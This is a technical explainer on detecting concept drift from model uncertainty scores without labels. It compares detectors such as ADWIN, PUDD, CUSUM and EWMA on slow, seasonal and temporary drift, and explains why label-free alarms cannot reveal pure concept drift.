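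ADWIN's false alarm tolerance $\delta$ is another weakness, because someone with a new stream and no correct answers would have little basis for choosing it. Winter and colleagues varied it between streams, from 0.1 for the gas sensors to $10^{-20}$ for the photographs. With independent scores, a tolerance of $10^{-20}$ would practically rule out false alarms, yet ADWIN still triggered between 43 and 52 retrainings on the photographs. With SWAG, 52 retrainings raised the coefficient by only 0.02. Real drift probably explains some of these alarms, but consecutive photographs also resemble each other, which breaks ADWIN's assumption of independence. Also, in a window of 1,000 scores, lowering $\delta$ from 0.002 to $10^{-20}$ only about doubles the main part of ADWIN's limit.

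### PUDD

An alarm before the error rises is unwanted in MD3, but it is the main purpose of PUDD. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, want to detect changes while the error rate is still stable. Their prediction uncertainty index is the probability that the model gives to all the wrong classes together:

$$u = 1 - p_y(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If the lender's model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting, then $u$ is 0.30 for a borrower who repays on time and 0.90 for one who defaults. The index can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so it is not a score in the sense of confidence or entropy. PUDD competes with detectors that monitor errors and offers the lender no earlier warning than they do if outcomes take months.

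Lu and colleagues process the stream in chunks, usually of 1,000 records. After each chunk, PUDD does the following:

1. Drop all data from before the last alarm.
2. Split the remaining chunks into an earlier and a later group, and repeat this for the other possible splits.
3. At each split, sort the index values of the correctly classified records into buckets. A clustering method chooses the buckets from the earlier group and keeps enough records in each for the test to be valid. All misclassified records go into one extra bucket.
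4. Compare the two groups' bucket counts with a chi-square test.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value from any split is below a threshold, such as $10^{-3}$.

The paper's main theoretical result relies on the extra bucket. This bucket's share of the records is the error rate, so two windows with identical histograms must have identical error rates, but the reverse is not true. Suppose that in one window, half the records have an index below 0.1 and half have an index above 0.9. In a second window, half are between 0.1 and 0.2 and half are between 0.8 and 0.9. With two classes, both windows have an error rate of 50%, but their histograms differ.

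Lu and colleagues conclude that the index is always at least as sensitive as the error rate. That holds for exact distributions but not necessarily for tests on limited data. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 13% between two windows of 1,000 records, while the correctly classified records keep the same pattern. A chi-square test on errors alone has an average statistic of about 5.4, above its 5% limit of 3.8. With five buckets for correct answers and one for errors, the average rises to about 9.4, but the limit rises to 11.1. The extra buckets add noise, so the test on the full histogram would miss this change more often.

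PUDD also tests many splits without correcting for their number. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, stating that the threshold limits false alarms for each test, not for the whole stream. With 20 chunks, PUDD tests 19 splits, and it tests them all again after the next chunk, so frequent false alarms are almost inevitable at a threshold of 0.1. This may explain why the strictest threshold, $10^{-5}$, gave the best results most often. Lu and colleagues instead take this result as a sign of high sensitivity.

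PUDD was compared with seven older detectors, including ADWIN, DDM, KSWIN and Page-Hinkley, on eight streams with three kinds of classifier. Detectors were ranked by the accuracy of the classifier after it adapted to alarms, averaged over 100 runs. PUDD came first in 17 of the 24 combinations of stream and classifier when the classifiers kept learning between alarms, and in 15 when they learned only at the start and after alarms. It also did best on a stream of images in which the classes that interested a simulated user changed over time.

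The comparison favoured PUDD in two ways. PUDD ran with three thresholds, so it had three chances to come first in each case. The older detectors received only one error rate per chunk, which gave them at most 100 values per stream, while PUDD used the index of every record. Even so, PUDD sometimes did much worse than an older detector. On the electricity stream, with a naive Bayes classifier that retrained only after alarms, the three versions of PUDD reached between 59% and 63%, compared with 70% for Page-Hinkley.

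Lu and colleagues also compared PUDD, this time with an ensemble of five networks, against five recent methods for learning from changing streams. PUDD came first on seven of eight streams and lost the other, flight delays, by more than five percentage points. On the six streams in the main table, its winning margins ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points. The text reports one of these margins as 2.8%, but the table shows 98.49% against 97.66%, a difference of 0.83 points.

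### Accuracy rewards frequent alarms

When a detector is judged by accuracy, the result reflects both the quality of its alarms and the benefit of retraining. On a stream that changes constantly, a recently trained model tends to do better, whatever prompted the retraining. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) examined this problem on 11 real streams in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. The seven detectors they tested use only input features, so the benchmark doesn't rank MD3, PUDD or the other detectors in this section, but those are commonly judged by the same measures.

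On most streams, accuracy rose with the number of alarms until the classifier had too little data to learn from between resets. The detector IBDD had the best accuracy on five streams, more than any other detector, and was the only one that could raise a new alarm immediately after the last.

Accuracy is misleading on two of the 11 streams because their records are mostly sorted by class, so the next record usually belongs to the same class as the last. On one, a stream of outdoor objects with 40 classes, always repeating the previous class would be right about 90% of the time, but the best combination of detector and classifier reached only 81%. Frequent resets raised accuracy there because they kept the classifier fitted mainly to the latest class.

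Lukats and colleagues also tried a measure called lift-per-drift, which divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms:

$$\text{lift-per-drift} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the detector} - \text{accuracy without it}}{\text{number of alarms}}.$$

Lift-per-drift has the opposite bias, favoring detectors that raise few alarms. If five alarms raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, the lift is 1.2 points per alarm. A detector that gains two points from a single alarm scores higher, even though the resulting classifier is less accurate. On seven of the 11 streams, settings with higher accuracy tended to have lower lift-per-drift.

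Known change times allow a direct measurement. Only one of the 11 streams was suitable, a record of insects in a trap whose temperature changed abruptly five times. For this stream, the researchers calculated the mean time ratio,

$$\text{MTR} = \frac{\text{mean time between false alarms}}{\text{mean detection delay}} \times (1 - \text{share of changes missed}).$$

IBDD's best setting scored 7.0, among the lowest results. A detector called D3 scored highest, at 104.6, with about 20,700 observations between false alarms and an average delay of 92, but that setting missed three of the five changes. BNDM, another detector in the benchmark, caught all five with an average delay of 146, but scored 33.7 because its false alarms were about four times as frequent. BNDM would be the better choice when missing a change is unacceptable. The ratio needs at least two false alarms to be defined, so a detector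 that raises none gets no score.

These results are the best from up to 72 settings per detector. Finding the best setting requires correct answers or known change times, which a monitor without labels doesn't have.

### Short streams and few known changes

The test streams are too short to measure the false alarm rates that a long-running service needs. On the altered Adult data, MD3 processed about 17,000 normal records without a false alarm between training and the change. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an ARL as low as about 5,700. A service that scores 1,000 inputs a day could then have a false alarm about every six days. *STUDD* (2021) tests a detector that compares a model with a second model trained to imitate it. It used 19 streams but cut them to at most 150,000 observations to save computing time, which would be at most five months of data for the same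 service.

The experiments also include few confirmed changes. The six altered data sets have one harmful change each, and the fully labelled tracker detected only five drifts in the four security streams. With so few events, one extra detection or false alarm can noticeably change the comparison between two methods.

The times of changes in real streams are usually unknown, and synthetic data are often unrealistic. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore adds known changes to seven real streams. It alters the mix of classes, swaps class labels, permutes features or filters the data by feature, and makes each change either abrupt or gradual. Researchers then know when the added changes occur, and the data keep their natural character, although the original streams may also contain unidentified drifts.

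Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled their six data sets to remove those hidden drifts. But shuffling also removes daily cycles and the similarity between neighbouring inputs, both of which can cause false alarms. MD3's low false alarm count on those data therefore comes from unusually favourable conditions. A realistic estimate would need a long period of normal operation with the inputs in their original order.

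## Why is slow drift harder to detect than abrupt change?

After an abrupt change, every score carries the same amount of evidence. When drift builds up slowly, the first scores look almost exactly like normal ones and carry almost none. For normally distributed scores, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations adds an average of $\delta^2/2$ per input to the log-likelihood ratio. If the mean rises by $b$ standard deviations with each input, the shift after $s$ inputs is $bs$, so the evidence after $t$ inputs is about

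$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{(bs)^2}{2} \approx \frac{b^2t^3}{6}.$$

Because of the cube, a monitor halfway to its alarm has gathered only an eighth of the evidence it needs.

The delay formula in the survey by Xie and colleagues implies that an alarm needs evidence of about $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$, where ARL is the average number of inputs between false alarms. For a service that accepts one false alarm in 365,000 inputs, this is 12.8. An abrupt shift of one standard deviation provides that much evidence in about 26 inputs. A mean that rises by 0.001 standard deviations per input takes about 425 inputs, even if the monitor's designer knew the drift rate in advance.

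### A CUSUM on a steady rise

An ordinary CUSUM is built for a constant shift, and its allowance $k$ cancels any drift smaller than $k$. Leave out the noise for a moment, so that the standardised score $t$ inputs after the start of the drift is exactly $bt$. The upper sum stays at zero until $bt$ exceeds $k$, which takes $k/b$ inputs. After that, the $s$-th input adds $bs$, so the sum grows to about $bs^2/2$ and reaches the limit $h$ when $s = \sqrt{2h/b}$. Therefore

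$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{k}{b} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{b}}.$$

With $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ and $b = 0.001$, the delay is $500 + 100 = 600$ inputs, and the sum stays at zero for the first 500. An abrupt shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per input and reaches the limit $h$ in about 10 inputs.

Noise shortens this delay, often by a lot, because scores scatter around their mean and a run of high scores can carry the sum over the limit while the drift is still smaller than the allowance. Knoth's manual page for a statistics package, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, lists published run lengths for a one-sided chart with $k = 0.5$, $h = 5.62$ and an ARL of about 1,730. The next table compares them with the noise-free formula.

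| Rise per input (SD) | Delay without noise | Delay with noise | Drift at the average delay (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 61.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.005 | 147 | 98.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 606 | 275 | 0.28 |
| 0.0005 | 1,150 | 412 | 0.21 |

Some of this apparent help from noise comes from false alarms. A chart with an ARL of 1,730 has about a 15% chance of raising an alarm within 275 inputs even if nothing drifts. The effect is clearest when drift is very slow. For a Shiryaev–Roberts chart with an ARL of 500 without drift, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift* gives an average of 382 inputs before an alarm when the mean rises by 0.0001 standard deviations per input. The mean has moved by only 0.04 standard deviations by then, so most of those alarms would probably have occurred without drift. At stricter thresholds, chance runs of high scores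 matter less and the delay is closer to the noise-free figure.

The chart takes longer to detect slower drift, but the last column of the table shows that the drift is also smaller when the alarm comes. Slow drift is therefore less of a concern than the delays suggest for a user who cares about the worst state the scores reach, but more of a concern for one who cares about how many inputs the drift affected. The shift summed over all inputs before the alarm is about 11 for the fastest drift in the table and about 42 for the slowest.

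Suppose the lender's mean confidence falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.89 over a year. The daily mean has a standard deviation of 0.006, so the fall is about 0.009 standard deviations per day. The same CUSUM on daily means would take about 66 days on average to raise an alarm, by which time mean confidence would be near 0.906. The lender's original rule, which raises an alarm when a day's mean falls below 0.892, would typically take about 100 days. If the whole fall happened overnight, either method would need at most two or three days.

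Charting single applications with the same $k$ would be a mistake here, because a fall of 0.02 is only 0.17 standard deviations of a single confidence. After a full year, the drift would still be far below the allowance of 0.5.

### Baselines that follow the drift

A CUSUM with a fixed baseline detects a steady rise eventually, because the gap between the scores and the baseline keeps growing. A monitor that compares two adjacent windows has no such guarantee. If each window holds $W$ inputs, their means differ by $bW$ however long the drift has lasted. With $W = 100$ and $b = 0.001$, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations and its standard error is $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$, so

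$$z = \frac{0.1}{0.14} \approx 0.7.$$

After 1,000 inputs the mean has moved by one standard deviation, and after 10,000 by ten, but the expected $z$ is still 0.7. Random variation will eventually trigger an alarm. With limits at three standard errors, about 1.1% of comparisons cross them, against 0.27% when nothing drifts. A monitor that makes one comparison every 100 inputs would therefore take about 9,000 inputs, on average, to raise an alarm.

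Larger windows make drift easier to detect because $z = bW^{3/2}/\sqrt{2}$ grows quickly with $W$. Windows of about 330 inputs would detect this drift in 90% of comparisons. A drift ten times slower would need windows of about 1,540 inputs for the same detection rate, and for any window length, some drifts are too slow to detect reliably.

Other baselines fall between these two designs. The table shows the gap between the current mean and the baseline for a rise of 0.001 per input after 1,000 normal inputs. For adjacent windows, it shows the gap between the two window means.

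| Baseline | Gap after 1,000 drifting inputs (SD) | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Average of all inputs so far | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| Moving average, updated by 1% at each input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adjacent window of 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A baseline that averages all scores so far absorbs up to half of the drift, which delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in the handbook for the data-stream software MOA, describes the same problem with DDM. DDM's error rate covers all examples since the last change, so many new ones may be needed before the rate moves noticeably. A baseline that moves 1% of the way towards each new score is much worse. It trails the drift by a constant $b/0.01 = 0.1$ standard deviations, so a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ that measures deviations from it rises only by chance. With these settings, the monitor cannot reliably detect any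 drift slower than $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ standard deviations per input.

ADWIN avoids this problem because its window keeps growing until it detects a change, so the scores from before the drift stay in it. Suppose the window holds 1,000 confidences with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the mean then falls by 0.001 standard deviations per input. With $\delta = 0.002$ and the variance-based version of the rule, the difference between the two parts of the window reaches the limit after about 750 inputs. If the 100 most recent scores were instead compared with an exact fixed baseline, their mean would be, on average, three standard errors below it after 350 inputs. Once ADWIN detects the change, it drops its oldest scores, and the drift so far becomes part of its new baseline.

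A check designed for gradual drift can have the same weakness. *MOSS* (2026) describes a production monitor that scores the quality of search and recommendation results every four hours. To detect gradual drift, it compares the mean score of the last seven days with that of the last 30, and warns when the gap reaches one point. Both windows move forward, so the baseline falls along with the score. If traffic is even, the windows' centres are 11.5 days apart, and a steady fall of two points a month produces a gap of only about 0.8. After two months, the score would be four points lower without this comparison triggering a warning. The monitor also compares the rates of low-scoring results, but over the same two windows. It is suited to detecting a noticeable decline over a few weeks, and would miss a slow one that lasts a year.

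### Step and gradual drift in experiments

Ackerman and colleagues at IBM tested both gradual and abrupt drift by replacing one class of images with another. They used 15 pairs of classes, such as animals and plants, in batches of 16 images. For each batch, the monitor measured the distance between the average features in the layer just before the network's output and those of the training images. After 59 normal batches, the second class either took over completely at batch 60 or grew in equal steps until it filled the 21st drift batch. A sequential test called a change point model then searched the distances for a change.

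| Distance measure | Batches to detect step drift | Batches to detect linear drift |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| Cosine distance | 7.0 | 18.1 |

In the linear version, the new class made up 86% to 93% of the images at the average alarm time. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the alarm for four of the 15 pairs came only after the replacement was complete.

The gap looks smaller when counted in images instead of batches. With the same measure, the network had received about 111 images of the new class at the alarm in the step version and about 156 in the linear version. Gradual drift nearly tripled the delay but raised the number of unfamiliar images by only 40%. The researchers' loss function similarly penalises delay according to how much of the new class has appeared, and on this loss the sequential test did about equally well on both kinds of drift.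 However, the loss is already close to its maximum after seven batches, so it can't separate the two kinds of drift very well.

The step delays are also uniform, at six to eight batches for every pair, although some pairs of classes are surely more alike than others. The test uses only the ranks of the distances, so once every new distance is larger than every old one, a bigger gap doesn't reduce the number of batches the test needs. A statistic that used the size of the gap would probably have given abrupt drift a larger advantage.

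In an earlier version of the experiment, two of the researchers measured the distance between each batch and the one before. They switched to measuring the distance from the fixed training set because this should make changes easier to identify. It should help with linear drift because the share of new images in neighbouring batches differs by less than five percentage points. For the step change, the old distances would have jumped once, at the batch where the classes switched, and then fallen back.

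Other comparisons also show slower detection of gradual change, but the size of the effect varies. In the tests by Farran, PITMonitor took more than twice as long to detect a change that phased in over 500 observations as one that happened at once. DDM's average delay rose from 405 observations to 666, and that of HDDM_A, another detector of rising errors, rose from 60 to 168. ADWIN took 27 in both cases, which is unlikely to hold in general. If the change phased in evenly, fewer than one of those 27 observations would have come from the new data on average, so the result may reflect the test streams more than ADWIN itself.

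In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, most detectors had a higher median F1 score, which reflects both missed changes and false alarms, for abrupt drift than for gradual drift. One detector ranked first on every data set when the benchmark permuted features abruptly, but its average rank fell to 3.3 when the permutation was gradual. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compared abrupt and gradual drift of the same final size in a small part of the data. Gradual drift took longer to detect at every size tested.

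These later studies mostly track errors or other quantities that need correct answers. Fewer studies compare gradual and abrupt drift using confidence scores. In the digit experiment from 2020, gradual drift took longest to detect, as it did elsewhere. The 2021 study by Ackerman and colleagues used only gradual drift in its sequential test, on the grounds that it is harder to detect, but its other results give a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a new kind of input grows by one percentage point of all inputs each month. The monitor for the digit network needed a share of about 1%, so it could raise an alarm after about a month. The monitor for the small-photograph network needed about 8% on average, excluding the class it never detected, so its alarm would take about eight months. After an abrupt jump to 10%, both monitors could respond with the first full window.

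Slow drift is also harder to detect when outcomes arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* spread its change over 20 steps of 500 people, with each step covering about 1.7 days. A one-week delay in outcomes set back the alarm on falling precision by several steps. Longer delays prevented the alarm altogether, but that result is less informative because the whole simulated period lasted only about a month.

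### Smaller allowances and slower averages

When drift is slow, the $k/b$ term dominates the delay formula, so the obvious remedy is a smaller allowance $k$. The equivalent for an EWMA is a smaller weight $\lambda$ on each new score. The next table compares one-sided charts that all have an ARL of about 1,730. The EWMA figures come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.

| Rise per input (SD) | CUSUM, $k=0.25$ | CUSUM, $k=0.5$ | CUSUM, $k=0.75$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.035$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.111$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.231$ |
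|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 317 | 377 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Halving the allowance $k$ from 0.5 to 0.25 shortens the detection delay by 44 inputs at a rise of 0.001 and lengthens it by less than one input at a rise of 1. The slowest EWMA does slightly better still on slow drift. These gains are modest because the threshold must increase as the allowance decreases. For an abrupt shift of two standard deviations, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 6.0 inputs with $k = 0.25$ and 4.3 with $k = 0.5$. The extra 1.7 inputs matter little to a busy service, but a lender that charts daily means would wait almost two more days.

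How small should the allowance be? Write $L$ for $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$. A threshold of $h = L/2k$ is high enough, and the noise-free delay becomes $k/b + \sqrt{L/(kb)}$. It is shortest at

$$k^* = \left(\frac{Lb}{4}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{3k^*}{b}.$$

For the service with $L = 12.8$ and a rise of 0.001 per input, the best allowance is about 0.15 and the delay is about 440 inputs. The user doesn't know $b$, but a rough guess adds little delay because the best allowance grows with the cube root of $b$. A drift eight times faster only doubles the best allowance, and using twice the best allowance lengthens the delay by 14%.

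A more serious problem is that a chart with a small allowance also reacts to small errors in the baseline. When the mean of 1,000 calibration scores is one standard error too low, the ARL of the service's CUSUM falls to about a third of its planned value with $k = 0.25$, and to about a fifth with $k = 0.15$ and a threshold set for the same planned ARL. Very slow drift and a slightly wrong baseline look the same in the scores at first, and distinguishing them requires a larger calibration set.

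### Designing for a trend

A likelihood ratio can also model the trend directly. If drift starts at input $s$ and the mean then rises by $b$ per input, the score $z_i$ contributes

$$\ell_i = \mu_i z_i - \frac{\mu_i^2}{2}, \qquad \mu_i = b\,(i-s+1).$$

Later scores get more weight because the drift should be larger by then. But the weights depend on when the drift started, so the simple CUSUM recursion no longer works in general, and the monitor has to compare many possible starting times.

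If the rate is known, a test built for the trend is only slightly faster than a CUSUM with the best allowance. The calculation at the start of this section gave 425 inputs for the ideal test and about 440 for the CUSUM. To this level of approximation, the CUSUM is only 4% slower, whatever the rate or ARL. Most of the loss on slow drift therefore comes from a poor choice of allowance, which is easy to fix.

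In practice, nobody knows the drift rate. The test could estimate it for every possible starting time or average the likelihood ratio over many rates, but Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, point out that both take a lot of computation. They instead design the test for a "least favourable law", the allowed pattern of change that is hardest to detect. For a rising mean, that could be the slowest drift the user still wants to catch. The test must also use the normal behaviour that looks most like drift. They prove that if such a pair exists and the test is optimal for it, the test also minimises the worst-case delay over all the allowed patterns.

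The method was applied to US infection counts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and to aircraft approaching an airport near Pittsburgh. Both signals tend to grow once they begin, as drift in a model's scores might. The guarantee doesn't cover drift slower than the assumed minimum. Choosing a very low minimum extends the guarantee to slower drift but delays detection of faster changes.

### Several time scales and a fixed anchor

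A user who wants to detect both fast and slow drift can run a chart tuned to each. To keep the total number of false alarms the same, each of the two charts needs twice the in-control ARL of a single chart. For the CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ in the table, this means raising the threshold from 9.7 to about 11. For a rise of 0.001 per input, the higher threshold adds roughly 30 inputs to the detection delay of 231.

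*MOSS* runs separate checks for gradual and sudden drops. The sudden check compares each run with the previous seven days, about 42 runs, and warns after a drop of 1.5 points. The gradual check has a lower threshold of one point because it averages over more runs. The monitor also flags a sudden rise of two points, since that is more likely to come from a data fault than from better results. The gradual check still uses a moving baseline, however, and would catch much slower declines if it used a fixed month from soon after deployment instead.

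Such a fixed anchor is the only remedy that works for drift of any speed, given enough time. Its drawback is that a lasting benign change keeps setting off the alarm until someone replaces the anchor. MOA describes a common automatic version, in which the current window becomes the new reference after each alarm. With slow drift, that window already contains the drift so far. If the lender accepts four successive falls of 0.01 as harmless, each new baseline looks reasonable next to the last, but confidence has dropped from 0.91 to 0.87. The lender could prevent this by also keeping the original calibration set and measuring the total distance from it at every replacement, which takes almost no extra storage or computing.

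A monitor that learns what to bet on from the whole history benefits from a fixed anchor only if its betting rule also forgets old scores.

### Seasons

MOA distinguishes gradual change from recurrent change, in which earlier distributions return, as summer data do each year. Over a few weeks, the two can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the lender's mean confidence normally swings between 0.90 and 0.92 over the year. At its fastest, this harmless swing changes confidence by about 0.00017 a day, three times as fast as a real decline of 0.02 a year.

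A seasonal swing of 0.01 is 1.7 standard deviations of the daily mean, so a CUSUM with an allowance of $k = 0.5$ would raise an alarm every year. Raising the allowance to 1.7 would largely stop those alarms, but the real decline would then take about 186 days just to pass the allowance, and the seasonal swing could hide it for longer.

Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year works better. Each month has about 12,000 applications, so the difference between two monthly means has a standard error of about 0.0015. If the previous year was normal and the cycle repeats exactly, the decline of 0.02 a year would reach three standard errors after about 100 days. However, the lender needs a full year of normal data before it can start, and cycles rarely repeat exactly.

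The baseline in the year-on-year comparison moves forward each year. If the decline is only 0.002 a year, the gap is always 0.002, little more than one standard error. To catch the decline, the lender would have to compare each later year with the first.

### Changes that fade before the alarm

Some drift grows and then disappears, as when a temporary promotion brings in unusual applicants. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per input for 300 inputs and then falls back at the same rate. The shift never exceeds 0.3 standard deviations, so without noise a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ would stay at zero throughout. But the average over the middle 400 inputs would be 0.2 standard deviations above an exactly known baseline, which is four standard errors.

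Watson and colleagues describe the finite moving average for such cases, which adds up the evidence in a window of fixed length. They note that it seems sensitive to a mismatch between the length of the window and the length of the change. In this example, the evidence would reach only 2.75 standard errors in a window of 100 at the peak, and only 2.0 in a window of 2,000 that covers the whole episode. Using several windows of different lengths would cover more cases, but would again require stricter thresholds.

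Their own method, the Temporary-Event-CUSUM, keeps the highest value that each CUSUM has reached:

$$G_t = \max(G_{t-1},\, W_t).$$

Replacing a CUSUM with its highest value so far provably changes nothing on a single stream, because both cross a threshold at the same moment. It helps when a change passes through several streams at different times, like a pollutant drifting across a field of sensors. If the promotion reached the lender's branches one after another, the first branch's CUSUM could return to zero before the last branch's began to climb. A sum of the highest values would still count both. But these values never fall, so a chance peak from months ago counts as much as one from today, and a monitor that runs for years would need to reset them periodically.

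## Does an alarm mean that the model has become less accurate?

An alarm means that the uncertainty scores have changed, which can happen while the model's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy can also fall without a change in the scores.

Suppose the inputs keep their distribution $p(x)$ and only the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between inputs and correct answers changes. A score is a fixed function $s(x)$ of the input, so the chance that it falls in some range $A$ is

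$$P(s(X) \in A) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \in A\}\; p(x)\,dx.$$

The correct answers don't appear in this formula, so a change in them can't affect the scores. The same is true of a whole stream. Whether a monitor has raised an alarm by time $t$ depends only on the first $t$ inputs. If their joint distribution is the same as before, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{changed}}(T \le t) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

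A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of unchanged streams will therefore also raise an alarm on 5% of these streams, no matter how often the model is now wrong.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) states the limit using the total variation distance $\delta_N$, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions of $N$ inputs. An alarm is one such event, so a change can raise its probability by at most $\delta_N$. If $\delta_N$ is 0.02, the chance of an alarm rises by at most two percentage points, even if the model's accuracy halves. The distance must cover all $N$ inputs jointly, because if single applications look the same as before but start to arrive in clusters, a monitor could still detect the change.

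### The same scores with different accuracy

Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment for every applicant. It gives 60% of applications a confidence of 0.97 and the other 40%, the hard ones, a confidence of 0.82. At first, its predictions are right for 97% of the first group and 82% of the second.

| Change | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 91% |
| Rents rise, and 40% of hard applicants default instead of 18% | 0.91 | 82% |
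| Hard applications fall to 20% of the total | 0.94 | 94% |
| Hard applications rise to 60% | 0.88 | 88% |
| Newcomers who look hard but repay like easy applicants replace a third of the easy ones | 0.88 | 91% |

When rents rise, the model makes twice as many mistakes, but no chart of its confidence raises an alarm. When hard applications become rarer, a chart with limits three standard errors on either side of 0.91 raises an alarm even though the model has become more accurate. The newcomers also cause a benign alarm. They produce exactly the same confidences as the increase in genuinely hard applications, so we can't distinguish the two cases from confidence alone.

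Even the alarm about genuinely hard applications is ambiguous, because overall accuracy has fallen but the model is as accurate as before on each kind of application. Retraining may not improve it. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of hard inputs in artificial data from 20% to 60%, and the accuracy of the best possible classifier fell from 91.7% to 88.7%.

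Experiments with pure concept drift can only confirm the proof. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes one on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. Monitors of the features, the model's output scores, their entropy and their confidence gave exactly the same readings with and without the drift, in every period. When Solozobov altered the features instead, the population stability index rose by up to 1.84 for the features and 0.92 for the output scores, far above the customary limit of 0.2. Ordinary drift over the 11 years of loans also pushed the paper's combined severity measure to its maximum in the later periods, so it could no longer register additional damage.

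Sanderink combined predicted errors over 10,000 images and detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With relabelled images, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. The same method reached only about 0.55 at recognising bad days for a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks. That result is weaker evidence for the limit, because having few stocks that are correlated would make detection hard anyway. A CUSUM on how well the rankings matched early returns, measured before the forecast period ended, reached 0.796. Such early outcomes avoid the limit because they carry information about the answers. For the lender, missed first payments could serve the same purpose.

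Concept drift seems to be common, though it may rarely occur without a change in the inputs. Kivimäki and colleagues looked for real tabular data in which only the inputs had shifted but found none, and every data set in a recent benchmark of such shifts contained concept drift. When concept drift comes with a change in the inputs, the monitor may still raise an alarm, but the alarm measures the change in the inputs, not the model's loss of accuracy.

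### When mean confidence equals accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that finding a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor. One direction is intuitive, because anyone who could measure every model's accuracy without labels could compare all models and keep the best. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels must therefore assume something about the shift.

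For mean confidence, the assumption is that the model is calibrated on the new data. For the confidence $S$ of a random new input, this means that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Averaging both sides over the new inputs gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct} \mid S)\big] = \mathbb{E}[S].$$

If the model is calibrated, mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, whatever the mix of easy and hard inputs. This is why mean confidence and accuracy match in the lender's table when only the share of hard applications changes. At a confidence of 0.82, the model is right about 87% of the time once the newcomers arrive and only 60% of the time after the rent increase, so it is no longer calibrated in either case.

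Even a calibrated model's accuracy varies by chance from batch to batch. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each answer as a coin toss whose probability of success is the confidence. For a batch of $n$ independent inputs, the standard deviation of the accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i)}.$$

For 400 of the lender's applications, this is 1.4 percentage points. With a mean confidence of 0.91, the day's true accuracy would usually be between about 88% and 94%.

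They tested the estimate with seven kinds of classifier on artificial data with two features. They calibrated each model on the original mix, then raised the share of hard inputs to 60% without changing the rule that determines the correct answers. With a straight boundary between the classes, the accuracy of XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, fell from 91.7% to 88.6%. In batches of 500 inputs, its mean confidence differed from its accuracy by about one percentage point on average, before and after the change.

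A circular pattern gave very different results. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, barely better than guessing, while its mean confidence was off by 27 points and so still suggested an accuracy of about 79%. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so it probably gave almost every input a confidence near 0.8. That was calibrated as long as 80% of its answers were right, but it didn't separate easy inputs from hard ones. (MD3's margin density likewise barely moved in one artificial test while the error rose by 50 points.)

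The estimate's error correlated closely with the calibration error, at 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circular one. This is unsurprising because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can never exceed the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps at different levels of confidence. But measuring the calibration error on new data requires the correct answers, so a monitor without them can't check whether its estimate is still accurate.

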